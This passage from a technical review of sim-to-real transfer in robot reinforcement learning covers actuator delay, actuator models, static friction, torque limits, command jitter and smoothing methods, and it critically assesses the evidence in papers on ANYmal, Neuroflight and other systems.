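Whether a policy transfers at all can depend on modelling the delay. For the flying and driving robot in *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025), researchers could not transfer their policy until the simulator included both the motors' response and a 20 ms delay in the readings. As with Minitaur, the account doesn't separate the two effects. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) also lists actuator delay and joint friction as essential to model for Bolt, a small two-legged robot, but the immediate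 collapse it reports came from not modelling friction accurately.

If the delay varies, one measured value isn't enough, so teams usually randomize the delay during training. In their randomized training, Tan and colleagues drew Minitaur's latency from 0 to 40 ms. Randomizing helps a policy handle a range of delays, but the policy may still do best near the delays it met most often. *Reflex* gives an example from simulated tests with a humanoid and thrown objects. A policy trained with random delays succeeded on 91.9% of throws with 60 ms of added delay and 82.7% with none. A policy trained without delay had its highest success rate, 84.5%, with no added delay. The researchers trained each version once, and repeated tests differed by up to six percentage points, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

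Randomization also makes training harder. *Hand-Eye Autonomous Delivery* (2025) reports that its humanoid jittered unless training included a delay, but that using a random delay in every simulated environment made training difficult. Using a fixed one-step delay in half of the environments sped up training and still prevented the jitter. Menlo's *How we achieved zero-shot sim2real for Asimov* (2026) recommends randomizing only what really varies on the robot, to avoid making the policy needlessly cautious.

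Another option is to give the policy information about the past. When an action takes k steps to have an effect, the latest reading doesn't reveal which recent commands are still on their way. The policy needs the reading together with those commands:

(sₜ, aₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₂, …, aₜ₋ₖ)

where s is the state of the robot and a is an action. Engineers can supply this list directly or use a network with memory that learns to keep track of it.

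In *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware*, Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus (2026) measured a delay of 76 ms in the servos of the Mini Pupper 2, a $300 four-legged robot, compared with under 5 ms for the motors on typical research robots. An LSTM, a network with memory, learned a stable gait under the 76 ms delay. A network without memory learned one only when the researchers increased the difficulty in stages. When they delayed the joint readings by a further 320 ms in simulation, the LSTM kept its rhythm and most of its leg movement, while the other network's movements shrank to about a third of the LSTM's.

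Late joint readings did little harm to the LSTM's performance, largely because it hardly depended on them. On the real robot, Weddington and colleagues replaced all the joint readings with predictions from a learned model of the servos, partly because the velocity estimates were extremely noisy. Only 6 of the policy's 60 inputs then came from real sensors, and those measured the body's tilt and rotation. The robot walked in every commanded direction, which is a useful result for cheap hardware, but this doesn't show that memory lets a policy make good use of late feedback.

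*Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays* (2026) reports a test in which a Franka arm had to follow a remote operator's movements through random delays of 90–290 ms. The system included an LSTM. Its average tracking error was 3.7 cm in simulation and 4.5 cm on hardware, with no further training on the real arm.

None of these methods recovers the reaction time lost to delay. Once a mass balanced 10 cm above a pivot is falling freely, its tilt doubles about every 70 ms. A controller with a 76 ms delay can't respond to an unexpected push until the tilt has roughly doubled, however well it was trained. Smoothing filters add further lag. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* advises putting the same filter in the simulator if the robot uses one.

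Engineers can avoid the problem by reducing the delay itself, if the hardware allows it. Menlo runs Asimov's policy on the robot's own control board, and replaced the chip that handles CAN messages with one that has larger buffers. It also switched to a version of Linux designed for predictable timing, which made the computer run hotter, so it had to add a fan. Menlo reports that several Asimov robots now walk on flat ground using a policy that wasn't tuned for each one, but it gives no trial counts.

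## Actuator models for legged robots

An actuator is the assembly that moves a joint: the motor, its gears, any springs, and the drive electronics. It causes part of the delay between a command and its effect and determines how much of the requested torque reaches the joint. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025) states that simulators that ignore these effects often encourage policies that are too aggressive or badly timed for a real robot.

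### From a joint command to a torque

In ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 32 kg, a command passes through several controllers and mechanical parts before it produces torque at a joint. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee et al., 2019) describes the steps. The policy sends a target angle, which a PD loop converts into a desired torque. A second controller converts the desired torque into a desired current, and a third converts the desired current into motor voltages. The motor turns gears that twist a spring, and the spring turns the joint. In this design, called a series elastic actuator, the spring protects the mechanism from impacts, and the robot can measure torque from how far the spring has twisted.

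Each step can change the size or timing of the torque. The formula for Minitaur's motors assumes that the current settles at once. A fuller version includes the motor's inductance, L:

L × di/dt = v − R·i − k·ω

Here v is the voltage, i the current, R the resistance, ω the motor's speed and k the motor constant, written Kt for Minitaur. Because of the inductance L, the current approaches a new value gradually, with a time constant of L/R. It therefore follows a rapidly changing command with some smoothing and a slight delay.

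Once the current has settled, the most torque the motor can deliver from a supply of voltage V is

maximum torque = k(V − k·ω) / R

The maximum torque a motor can deliver falls linearly with speed and reaches zero at ω = V/k, where V is the supply voltage and k is the motor's back-EMF constant. At half that speed, the motor can deliver half its standstill torque. Limits on current and heat usually also cap the torque at low speed.

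Gears with a ratio of N multiply the motor's torque by N and divide its speed by N. They also multiply the motor's effective inertia at the joint by N² and add friction. Viscous friction grows with speed and acts much like the damping term in a PD loop. Static friction holds a joint still until the torque exceeds a threshold F. Under a PD loop with proportional gain Kp, a resting joint won't move until its position error exceeds F/Kp, so small commands have no effect.

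These quantities also drift. For example, a motor responds differently to the same command once it has heated up (see the review *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, 2024).

### Why ANYmal needed more than a formula

Minitaur's motors drive its legs directly, without gears or springs, so a motor formula corrected for saturation described the motors well. Hwangbo and colleagues argue that this approach doesn't extend to the more complex actuators common on larger robots. An earlier physical model of ANYmal's actuator had nearly a hundred parameters, which engineers had to measure or take from data sheets. They couldn't directly measure some of the actuator's internal states, such as the motor's velocity.

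The spring adds a difficulty because its response time depends on the size of the change in torque. If a spring supplies 300 newton metres (Nm) per radian of twist and the motor can wind it at 10 radians per second, a 3 Nm change takes at least 1 ms and a 30 Nm change at least 10 ms. A single fixed delay in the simulator can therefore match the small changes or the large ones, but not both.

Hwangbo and colleagues simulated the robot's rigid links and its contact with the ground using ordinary physics, and used a small neural network to model only the actuators. This actuator network predicts the torque a real joint will deliver from the joint's position error and velocity now, 0.01 seconds ago and 0.02 seconds ago. The short history makes it possible to estimate states that aren't measured directly. The network has three hidden layers of 32 units and about 2,400 parameters.

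To collect training data, the researchers moved the robot's feet along sine waves with amplitudes of 5 to 10 cm and frequencies of 1 to 25 Hz, and disturbed the robot by hand. The feet repeatedly touched and left the ground, as they would in walking. Recording all twelve joints 400 times a second produced more than a million samples in under four minutes. Networks trained on a narrower range of frequencies made the simulated robot oscillate unnaturally.

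The researchers compared the network's predictions with measured torques and with an ideal actuator, which delivers any commanded torque instantly:

| Test data | Error of actuator network | Error of ideal actuator |
|---|---|---|
| Sine-wave data kept out of training | 0.74 Nm | 3.55 Nm |
| Data recorded while trained policies walked | 0.97 Nm | 5.74 Nm |

The network's error was about 30% higher on the walking data, which differed from its training data, but remained far below the ideal actuator's. ANYmal's joints can deliver up to 40 Nm.

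To test whether the network was necessary, the team used the same procedure to train policies with two other actuator models. One was the ideal actuator. The other was a physical model that ran the actuator's own control software with measured parameters, and the team spent more than a week tuning it by hand. With either policy, the physical robot's legs shook violently and it fell before completing a single step.

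This hardware ablation is strong evidence that the actuator model determined whether the policy transferred, though the paper doesn't report how many training runs or attempts it covers. The evidence for a more specific cause is weaker, because Hwangbo and colleagues say the shaking was probably due to badly modelled delays but didn't test delay separately. They also give no torque error for the hand-tuned model, so its accuracy is unknown.

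The policy trained with the network walked for five minutes without a failure. In a 30-second test with random commands, its average velocity error was 0.143 metres per second, compared with 0.231 for the best existing controller. The paper describes the older controller's error as about 95% higher, but it is 62% higher based on these figures. A second policy ran at 1.58 metres per second in simulation and 1.5 on the robot, beating ANYmal's previous record of 1.2. A third got the robot back on its feet from all nine fallen positions tested, including one nearly upside down.

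The team used these policies for more than three months without retraining them. During that time, the robot gained about 2 kg of equipment and a new drive with a spring three times stiffer than the original. The policies evidently tolerated some error in the springs, which makes it more likely that the hand-tuned model's main fault lay elsewhere, perhaps in its delays. The paper doesn't give the hours of use or the number of falls.

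### Static friction and narrow training data

An actuator network may also solve only part of the problem. In *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025) worked with Saturn Lite, a 32 kg six-legged Lenovo robot with waterproof joints. They first trained a policy with ordinary domain randomization, varying properties such as motor inertia, damping and strength. With this policy, the physical robot walked backward but fell when it tried to walk forward.

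Hu and colleagues fitted an actuator network solely to their recordings of a legged robot walking backward on flat ground. A policy trained with this network could walk forward on flat ground but failed on stairs. The researchers suspect that the data were too narrow.

Next, they measured the motors themselves. With no load, the static friction in a lower-leg motor was about 0.44 Nm, roughly nine times that of the Unitree Go1, a common four-legged research robot. Removing the sealing rings reduced it by 70%. The team added static friction to the simulator and varied it from zero to 1.2 times its nominal value. They then compared policies from all three methods in a second simulator, Webots, and on the robot:

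| Training method | In Webots | On the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Randomization without static friction | Best performance | Walked backward, fell going forward |
| Actuator network | Moved abnormally, then failed | Walked forward unsteadily, failed on stairs |
| Randomization with static friction | Jittered and jumped, but climbed stairs | Walked stably and climbed stairs |

Researchers often test a policy in a second simulator before risking the hardware. In this case, the policy that did better in that test could not walk forward on the robot. The test was probably misleading because the joints in both simulators lacked the real robot's friction.

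Adding static friction and retraining is close to a hardware ablation, which makes friction a credible cause. The case is weaker because the paper reports no trial counts and the measured friction, 0.44 Nm, is only about 1% of the motor's maximum torque. With a Kp of 50 Nm per radian, that friction would hold a joint still for position errors of up to half a degree, which doesn't seem enough to topple a six-legged robot. The effect may be larger when the robot is standing, because friction in gears usually rises under load. Training with varied friction may also have made the policy more tolerant of some other fault. Running the original policy on a robot without sealing rings would help to separate these explanations, but Hu and colleagues kept the rings in for waterproofing.

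Low static friction doesn't guarantee an easy transfer either. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, report "significant challenges" in transferring a policy to the Go1 before they added an actuator network. They give no figures for the earlier attempts, but joint friction probably doesn't explain the difficulty if the Go1's motors have as little static friction as Hu and colleagues measured. The network may have been correcting for delay or some other property of the motors.

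### When a network must predict beyond its data

Early in training, a simulated robot falls over constantly. The actuator model has to produce sensible torques during those falls, even if engineers fitted it only to recordings of normal walking.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model*, met this problem with a four-legged robot weighing over 300 kg. Oil pressure drives its joints, and all 24 cylinders share one pump, so movement in one joint can affect the pressure available to another. Letting such a robot fall repeatedly to collect data would be dangerous and expensive. Hwangbo, who had led the work on ANYmal's actuator network, was a co-author, but this time the team chose a formula:

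next torque = a × (target − angle) + b × torque − c × velocity + impact term

The first term represents the position controller, the second carries over most of the present torque, and the third represents resistance from the fluid. The impact term acts only when the present torque points away from the target, as it can when a leg hits the ground hard. The model has four coefficients, which the team fitted to 20 seconds of walking.

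The researchers also fitted three kinds of neural network to the same 20 seconds of data. In five further walks, the typical torque error was 7 to 11 Nm for the formula and 27 to 42 Nm for the best network. When the researchers tried to train walking policies with the networks, training never converged to a stable result. They attribute this to falls and impacts that were not in the data used to fit the networks.

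Twenty seconds is very little data for a neural network, and it covered a much narrower range of motion than ANYmal's four minutes. The torque comparison may also favour the formula, which predicts the torque one millisecond ahead from its present value. Torque changes little in a millisecond, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the networks received the present torque too. The failed training runs are better evidence of the practical problem than the torque comparison is.

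Lee and colleagues compared their formula with two simpler approaches on hardware. A policy trained to command torques directly, with no actuator model, reached 0.4 metres per second. At higher speeds, the real torque lagged behind the commands and the robot tipped forward. A policy trained with a stiff PD loop in place of the actuator model reached 1 metre per second but didn't lift its feet high enough to clear obstacles. The policy trained with the formula walked smoothly at 1 metre per second. All the tests were on a flat indoor floor, and none of the policies tested on the robot had been trained with a network.

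Schneider, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks*, found that a neural network modeled a robot arm's actuators substantially more accurately than a physical model with 37 fitted parameters, especially over a single time step. Air-filled artificial muscles pull the arm's four joints through tendons. The muscles' response depends on their past movements, and the friction in the tendons changes with the arm's position. Policies trained with the network could catch a ball in a cup and play table tennis on the real arm.

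This network also worked without torque sensors, which Hwangbo's method requires. Schneider and colleagues trained it to produce torques that made the simulated arm reach the same positions as the real one. For a small time step Δt, the two kinds of error are related by

position error = Δt² × M⁻¹ × torque error

where M describes how mass is distributed in the arm. The same torque error can therefore matter more in one joint or posture than in another, and training on positions takes this into account. Compared with a similar network trained on torques calculated from the arm's motion, it reduced the position error by 6% over one step and 32% over one second.

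The network had about 1.4 hours of data, roughly 250 times as much as there was for the hydraulic robot, and the physics was harder to write down. These differences could explain the opposite results even if neither kind of model is better in general. A short formula is safer when engineers understand the mechanism and have little data, while a network is better when the mechanism is hard to describe and data are plentiful, provided the data cover the motions that training will produce.

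### Torque limits at high speed

A robot that runs fast can reach the voltage limit of its motors. If the simulator allows full torque at any speed, the policy can learn a sprint that the real motors cannot power.

Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, modelled this limit for BlackPanther2, a 36.5 kg four-legged robot. The simple formula for maximum torque is too generous for its brushless motors. When such a motor spins quickly under load, part of the supply voltage goes to a component that produces no torque. The two components act at right angles, so they must satisfy

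(torque voltage)² + (cross voltage)² ≤ (voltage limit)²

If the cross voltage reaches 60% of the limit, at most 80% of the limit remains for producing torque. This motor model, like Minitaur's, includes saturation at high current.

The researchers trained policies with different versions of the motor model, then tested them in a separate simulator with realistic limits. The policy trained with the full model reached a top speed of 12.4 metres per second. Leaving out the cross voltage reduced this to 11.7, and using a torque limit that did not fall with motor speed reduced it to 11.0. In the last case, the policy had learned to rely on torque that was unavailable in the test simulator, and the robot's body pitched back and forth near top speed.

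The real robot, using the full model, reached 11.65 metres per second outdoors and 13.2 on a treadmill. The paper reports no hardware results for the simpler motor models, so it compares the models only in simulation.

Tao and colleagues also list published speeds for other running robots. Outdoors, BlackPanther2 ran about 6% slower than in simulation, compared with 9%, 32% and 39% for three earlier methods. These studies used different machines, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from modelling the motors. BlackPanther2 also ran faster on a treadmill than its simulated maximum, which suggests that the test procedure affects these comparisons too.

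*High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* fitted the torque limits to hardware data instead of deriving them from the motor's electrical properties. In its first deployments, Spot produced less torque than expected, swung its legs too slowly and overshot its joint targets. The paper chose eight parameters that could explain this, two for joint friction and six for the relationship between torque and speed.

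They fitted these parameters by running a policy on the real and simulated robots and comparing the distributions of joint positions, velocities and actions. Replaying commands would have made fitting difficult, because small errors accumulate and the onboard sensors don't measure everything needed to start the simulated robot in the same state. One of their two measures, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest total shift needed to turn one distribution into the other. A search algorithm tried ten sets of parameters in each of 100 rounds, looking for the smallest difference.

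After one round of fitting and retraining, Spot ran at more than 5.2 metres per second, over three times the top speed of its standard controller. The researchers didn't randomize joint friction or torque limits during training. This shows that a few well-chosen parameters can be enough for a fast robot, but because all eight parameters changed together, we can't tell whether each fitted value is physically correct.

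Parameters can also be fitted to data from the whole robot. According to Tao and colleagues, *Towards bridging the gap* (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, 2025) identifies ANYmal's parameters from movements that sweep through a range of frequencies. Tao and colleagues object that such data mix the effects of the actuators with those of the body and its contacts, so a wrong motor parameter may be hard to recognise.

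### Randomizing the simulator or changing the robot

Broad randomization requires less hardware data than any of these models, but it covers only effects that the simulator includes. For Saturn Lite, varying inertia, damping and motor strength could not reproduce a joint that stays still until the torque passes a threshold. Randomizing static friction over a wide range worked, but the team first had to identify it as the missing effect and add it to the simulator.

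Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, object that randomization costs performance, while fitted and learned models need new data whenever someone replaces an actuator. They leave the simulator's simple joint model alone and make the real joint imitate it. A controller on each joint calculates how the simulated joint would respond to a command, drives the motor to follow that response, and corrects any remaining error. For a given command, the result is

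actual response = (1 + ΔP / (1 + PK)) × desired response

where P is the behaviour of the real joint, ΔP is the relative error in the engineers' model of it, and K is the strength of the feedback. If PK is 9, only a tenth of the modelling error remains.

On a single servo with a 99:1 gearbox, the average deviation from the simulated motion fell from 2.8 degrees with the factory controller to about 0.15 degrees with the new controller. In a reaching task with a seven-joint arm, the hand's position error fell from 37 mm to 2.6 mm. A simpler hand-tuned PD loop reduced that error to 4.7 mm and followed the hand's speed more closely than the new controller did. Each result comes from five trials.

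The researchers also used their controller on a humanoid, which walked forward stably. This is encouraging for legged robots with high gear ratios, but the demonstration doesn't establish how much the controller contributed.

The method cannot make a motor exceed its torque or speed limits. Delay also restricts how strong the feedback can be before the joint oscillates. A real leg may give way less on landing than its simulated copy, because an outside force pushes the simulated joint away from its target, while the real controller acts to cancel that force as a disturbance.

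### When a more accurate simulator makes learning harder

Accurate actuator models can also interfere with training. When Hu and colleagues put the measured static friction directly into their simulator, the robot learned to stand still. They think the friction blocked most of the erratic movements that a policy uses to explore early in training. Gradually introducing friction to an already trained policy got the robot moving, but on hardware it jittered so badly that it could barely stand. Training with a wide range of friction values finally worked, perhaps because the range included some nearly frictionless joints on which the policy could learn to walk.

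Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, cite this work in arguing that efforts to improve transfer can impede learning, particularly for large humanoids. A heavy robot needs a high Kp to hold its joints up against gravity. If every dimension grows by a factor of c, its mass grows by c³ and the length of its limbs by c, so the required Kp grows by about c⁴. They assume that the available motor torque grows only by c³. Then

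Kp / maximum torque ∝ c

A robot twice as large would reach its torque limit at half the joint error. During training, the policy explores by trying random joint targets, many of which would require more torque than a large robot's motors can deliver. Lowering Kp makes learning easier, but the simulated joints then no longer match the real ones.

Their solution is to train two policies. For Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik, they trained the first policy in a deliberately simplified simulator with low gains and no joint friction, latency or torque limits. They trained a separate network to predict the motion this policy produced. They then trained the second policy to imitate that motion in an accurate simulator with the real robot's gains, and transferred it to Apollo without further training.

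The argument is plausible, but the paper gives no controlled comparison with training directly in the accurate simulator. It also gives no reason to omit the actuator model, because the policy that runs on Apollo still has to train with realistic joints after learning to walk from the first policy.

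## Jittering commands, saturated motors and damaged hardware

A policy can learn commands that damage the machine even with an accurate actuator model. Policies trained by reinforcement learning often switch rapidly between high and low commands, sometimes from one actuator limit to the other. This jitter can develop in a simulator with no feedback delay, though delay can cause similar oscillation.

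### Why training favours extreme commands

Suppose the state x of a plant responds to a command u according to

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x) · u

where u can range from −u_max to u_max. If V(x) is the reward a policy can expect from state x onwards, then over a short time Δt the choice of u changes that reward by

V′(x) · g(x) · u · Δt

When the reward doesn't depend directly on u, this expression is a straight line in u, so the best command is at one of the two limits. V′(x) changes sign as x passes its target, so a tiny error can swing the command from one extreme to the other. Control engineers call this bang-bang control. Xu and Tran (2026) point out in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* that a small time step, which usually makes a simulation more accurate, also lets the command alternate faster.

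*Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) reports the same tendency in a very simple task. The policy had to move a number to a target, with no noise or inertia, and the ideal command equalled the remaining distance. The trained policies instead pushed hard in one direction or the other and oscillated around the target.

On a drone, a reward based only on tracking error barely registers fast jitter, because the simulated motor smooths it out. If the motor's speed follows commands with a time constant τ, an oscillation of frequency f shrinks by a factor of

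1 / √(1 + (2πfτ)²)

With τ = 20 ms, a 330 Hz oscillation shrinks to about 2% of its original size before it reaches the propeller. The simulated drone hardly moves, so the policy loses almost no reward. Penalising the size of each command doesn't discourage the oscillation either, since alternating between +5 and −5 volts incurs the same penalty as holding 5 volts.

### What jitter does to a machine

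In *Neuroflight* (2019), Koch, Mancuso and Bestavros explain how jitter can destroy a drone's motor. Rapid changes of speed draw large currents through the windings, and the heat can break down the insulation and short the motor. For a winding of resistance R carrying a current i,

heat per second = R × average of i²

A steady current of 5 amps through a motor winding of resistance R produces 25R watts of heat. A current that alternates evenly between 0 and 10 amps produces an average of 50R watts, twice the heat for the same average torque.

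A drone's gyroscope sits on the same frame as the motors and picks up their vibration, so a policy that reacts strongly to small changes in its readings can turn that vibration into more jitter. Koch and colleagues observed that adding noise to the simulated gyroscope during training reduced motor oscillations on the real drone. This feedback could explain the improvement, but they didn't measure the vibration, and ordinary sensor noise could explain it equally well.

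Commands near the limit leave less room for control. A quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, turns by running some motors faster than others. If a motor is already at full power, the controller can't speed it up to correct a tilt. In Neuroflight, large commands from the policy also cut the pilot's throttle:

throttle added to each motor = T × (1 − max yᵢ)

Here T is the throttle the pilot requests and yᵢ is the policy's command to motor i, from 0 to 1. If the pilot requests 60%, each motor receives an extra 48% when the largest yᵢ is 0.2, but only an extra 6% when the largest yᵢ is 0.9.

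The simulator encouraged large commands because it pinned the drone at its centre of mass, so the drone could rotate but not rise. Running all four motors equally hard kept the simulated drone still but would have made a real one climb. Koch and colleagues added a reward for low output, which reduced the commands by about 91%.

### Three attempts at a smooth drone controller

Neuroflight replaces the PID controller in a racing drone's firmware with a small neural network. A PID controller is a PD loop with an added integral term, which builds up while an error persists. The pilot commands a rotation rate about each axis, and the network controls the motors to achieve it.

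The first version rewarded the policy for keeping successive commands close together once the tracking error was small:

smoothness reward = β × Σᵢ max(0, D − (Δyᵢ)²)

Here Δyᵢ is the change in the command to motor i since the last step, D is the largest squared change that still earns a reward, and β sets the weight. This term and the other changes to training reduced the average change between commands by 88% in simulation. The real drone, NF1, performed rolls and flips, but its average tracking error was 15 degrees per second, compared with 2.8 when the researchers replayed the pilot's commands in simulation. Wind gusts exceeded 30 miles per hour during the flight, and the simulated drone had the frame of a different, much heavier aircraft, so jitter was only one possible cause of the increase.

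Koch and colleagues report that their network beat a tuned PID controller, whose average error was 4.2 degrees per second, but they compared the two only in simulation. The PID controller also had its integral gain set to zero on every axis, which made it a PD controller.

Members of the same Boston University group later tested an improved Neuroflight policy against a PID controller on the real drone. In *How to Train your Quadrotor* (2020), Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues state that only one of dozens of Neuroflight policies had been controllable in flight. They had to limit their tests of that policy because the motors overheated. None of the three drone papers reports a burned-out motor.

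The group tried two remedies. The first, RE+AL, changed the reward. Neuroflight had added its reward terms together, so a policy could make up for jitter by doing well on another term. RE+AL scores tracking, smoothness and thrust from 0 to 1 and takes their geometric mean:

reward = (tracking × smoothness × thrust)^(1/3)

The ordinary average of the scores 1, 0.1 and 1 is 0.7, but their geometric mean is 0.46. RE+AL also gives the policy its previous command as an input, because without it the policy can't reliably avoid a large change from that command.

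The second remedy, CAPS, leaves the reward alone and adds two penalties directly to the training objective J:

J_CAPS = J − λ_T L_T − λ_S L_S

L_T = ‖π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)‖

L_S = ‖π(sₜ) − π(s̄ₜ)‖

The temporal penalty, L_T, compares the policy's commands in successive states. The spatial penalty, L_S, discourages large responses to sensor noise by comparing the policy's command in state sₜ with its command in s̄ₜ, a copy of sₜ with small random changes. The weights λ_T and λ_S set the strength of the two penalties.

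To measure jitter, the CAPS study breaks the motor commands into frequencies and calculates

Sm = 2/(n·f_s) × Σᵢ Mᵢ fᵢ

where Mᵢ is the strength of the component at frequency fᵢ, n is the number of components and f_s is the sampling rate. A higher Sm means rougher commands. The table combines the results from the two papers, with Sm multiplied by 1,000:

| Controller | Tracking error in flight (degrees/s) | Current in flight (A) | Sm in simulation | Sm in flight |
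|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 3.23 | 4.30 |
| RE+AL | 4.20 | 5.86 | not reported | not reported |
| Temporal penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 0.056 | 1.10 |
| Spatial penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.021 | 0.37 |
| CAPS (both penalties) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.021 | 0.16 |

At these currents, NF1's 1.5 amp-hour battery would last about 4 minutes with Neuroflight, 11 with PID and 19 with CAPS. In an earlier test with the drone idling on the ground, the currents for Neuroflight and PID differed by only 0.07 amps, so the idle test gave little indication of how much power Neuroflight would use in flight.

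Neuroflight's jitter was already visible in simulation, where its Sm was eleven times that of the PID controller. The reality gap therefore can't fully explain the jitter, although every controller was rougher in flight.

Mysore and colleagues report that CAPS cut power consumption by almost 80% compared with Neuroflight. With CAPS, the drone drew 40% less current than with PID, but its tracking error was 85% higher. The researchers considered this error acceptable for real flight, but a drone may use less power simply because it responds less sharply.

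The researchers trained ten policies with CAPS and also flew policies trained with each penalty alone, which showed that the penalties affected the commands. With the temporal penalty alone, commands were smooth in simulation but about twenty times rougher in flight, probably because the simulator included too little of the noise and unmodelled motion that the real drone encountered. The spatial penalty alone gave smoother flight but the worst tracking. Using both penalties gave the smoothest commands, with tracking better than with the spatial penalty alone but worse than with the temporal penalty alone.

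RE+AL had a lower average error than PID and drew less current, and its developers claim that it outperformed a well-tuned PID controller. The evidence for better tracking is modest. RE+AL's error varied by 1.14 degrees per second between policies, more than its average advantage of 0.81 over PID, and the two controllers had nearly equal error on pitch. The researchers tuned the PID controller with the standard Ziegler–Nichols method, whose settings engineers often refine by hand, so an expert might have tuned it better.

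The improvement over Neuroflight is more convincing, because every RE+AL policy could fly. RE+AL used the same improved drone model and physics engine as Neuroflight, so better physics can't explain the difference. But the researchers changed the reward, the policy's inputs and the practice commands together, and didn't test each change separately on the drone. They also noticed that longer training made the commands on the real drone noisier, though they call this preliminary.

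Penalizing changes in a policy's commands too strongly can prevent it from making the movements a task requires. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that CAPS, which uses such a penalty, lost accuracy in two simulated pattern-following tests. CAPS scored −18.6 and −20.7, while a variant that targets zigzags in the commands scored −14.3 and −14.2 (higher is better).

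### Filtering or limiting the commands

Instead of training the policy to produce smoother commands, engineers can smooth them on the way to the motors. A simple low-pass filter mixes each new command uₜ with the previous filtered command:

aₜ = β aₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) uₜ

With β = 0.8, the filter shrinks a command that flips sign at every step to a ninth of its original size. Slow changes keep their size but arrive about β/(1 − β) = 4 steps late. If the policy was trained without the filter, its training did not include this delay.

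In the CAPS study, Mysore and colleagues added filters to a trained policy in their number-moving task. Two filters caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a third caused a complete loss of control. Training with a filter worked on some simple tasks when the policy received a history of past states, but it did not work on the drone. The policy needs that history for the same reason it needs one under a delay.

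Adding a filter after training can still help on some machines. *Heavy Metal Acrobatics* (2026) describes policies that balance a skid-steer loader, a compact construction vehicle. One policy could run on the real machine without a filter, but a filter with β = 0.8 improved its behaviour. The filter's four steps of lag may matter little to a heavy vehicle that responds slowly.

A rate limit restricts how far the command can move in one step:

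aₜ = aₜ₋₁ + clip(uₜ − aₜ₋₁, −Δ, Δ)

Here clip keeps the change between −Δ and Δ. Changes smaller than Δ pass through without delay, so small jitter remains, but large corrections are delayed. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) both limits and penalizes these changes. With the mildest penalty, the aircraft's commanded pitch rate still switched frequently, so the researchers added a filter. The filter's settings imply a lag of about 70 ms for slow changes.

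Controllers that plan by comparing random sequences of commands can also filter the random variations before the comparison. *Empowering Multi-Robot Cooperation via Sequential World Models* (2025) does this, so its planner evaluates smoother commands, and the method adds no filter between the chosen command and the motor.

### The cart that broke its wheels

Xu and Tran damaged their equipment with an unfiltered policy meant to move a motorised cart so that a hanging pendulum swung upright. A separate policy would then balance the pendulum. The swing-up policy succeeded in simulation, but on the real cart the voltage went from −6.5 to +9.1 in 0.02 seconds, then later jumped almost as far in the other direction. The cart slipped as it reversed and its plastic wheels broke, ending the experiment after about two seconds.

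The recorded voltages make rapid switching a convincing immediate cause of the damage. Xu and Tran suggest that sensor noise and model errors caused the switching. Adding noise to the simulation reproduced violent switching, which supports sensor noise as a cause.

They then put a filter with a time constant of 0.3 seconds into both the simulator and the real controller. With commands limited to ±10 volts, this filter can't change the voltage faster than

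20 volts / 0.3 seconds ≈ 67 volts per second

The voltage changes that preceded the damage had exceeded 750 volts per second. Xu and Tran applied the filter only to the swing-up policy. Near upright, the pendulum's tilt doubles about every 0.15 seconds, so a 0.3-second lag from the filter would have made balancing much harder.

Xu and Tran also varied the simulator's parameters in several ways while training with the filter, but only one of the resulting policies succeeded on the real cart. For that policy, they varied three motor parameters by up to 5%. Policies trained with the filter but without this randomization couldn't bring the real pendulum anywhere near upright, even though they had succeeded in more than 80 of 100 simulated runs with the strongest disturbances.

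The successful policy brought the pendulum near upright in about two seconds in simulation, but typically took 15 to 40 seconds on hardware. Xu and Tran describe their tests as limited, and they trained the successful version under only one set of conditions, so luck in training may have contributed to its success.

### Persistent errors in a fusion reactor

Saturation can also affect machines without moving joints. A tokamak is an experimental fusion reactor that uses magnetic coils to hold a hot plasma in place, and its power supplies act as the actuators. A supply with maximum voltage V can change the current in a coil of inductance L by at most about V/L amps per second when resistance is small. If a simulator allowed faster changes, a policy could learn corrections that the real supply couldn't deliver.

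In 2022, Degrave and colleagues published work on using reinforcement learning to control plasma in TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. In a follow-up, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), Tracey and colleagues addressed three weaknesses of reinforcement learning relative to conventional control: limited accuracy, steady-state error and the time needed to learn a new task. They report that experiments on TCV confirmed the improvements seen in simulation.

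A steady-state error is one that remains after the system has settled. It could come from a power supply that delivers slightly less voltage than the simulator predicts or from a mistake in the plasma model, so the error alone isn't evidence of a power-supply fault.

Neuroflight had a similar problem in flight. Its pitch rate was consistently off by about 10 degrees per second, and Koch and colleagues suspected that the mismatch between the simulated and real frames was the cause. The integral term of a PID controller would gradually correct such an offset, but Neuroflight's network received only the current error and its latest change, so it had no record of how long the error had lasted.

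## Sensor noise and images the simulator did not produce

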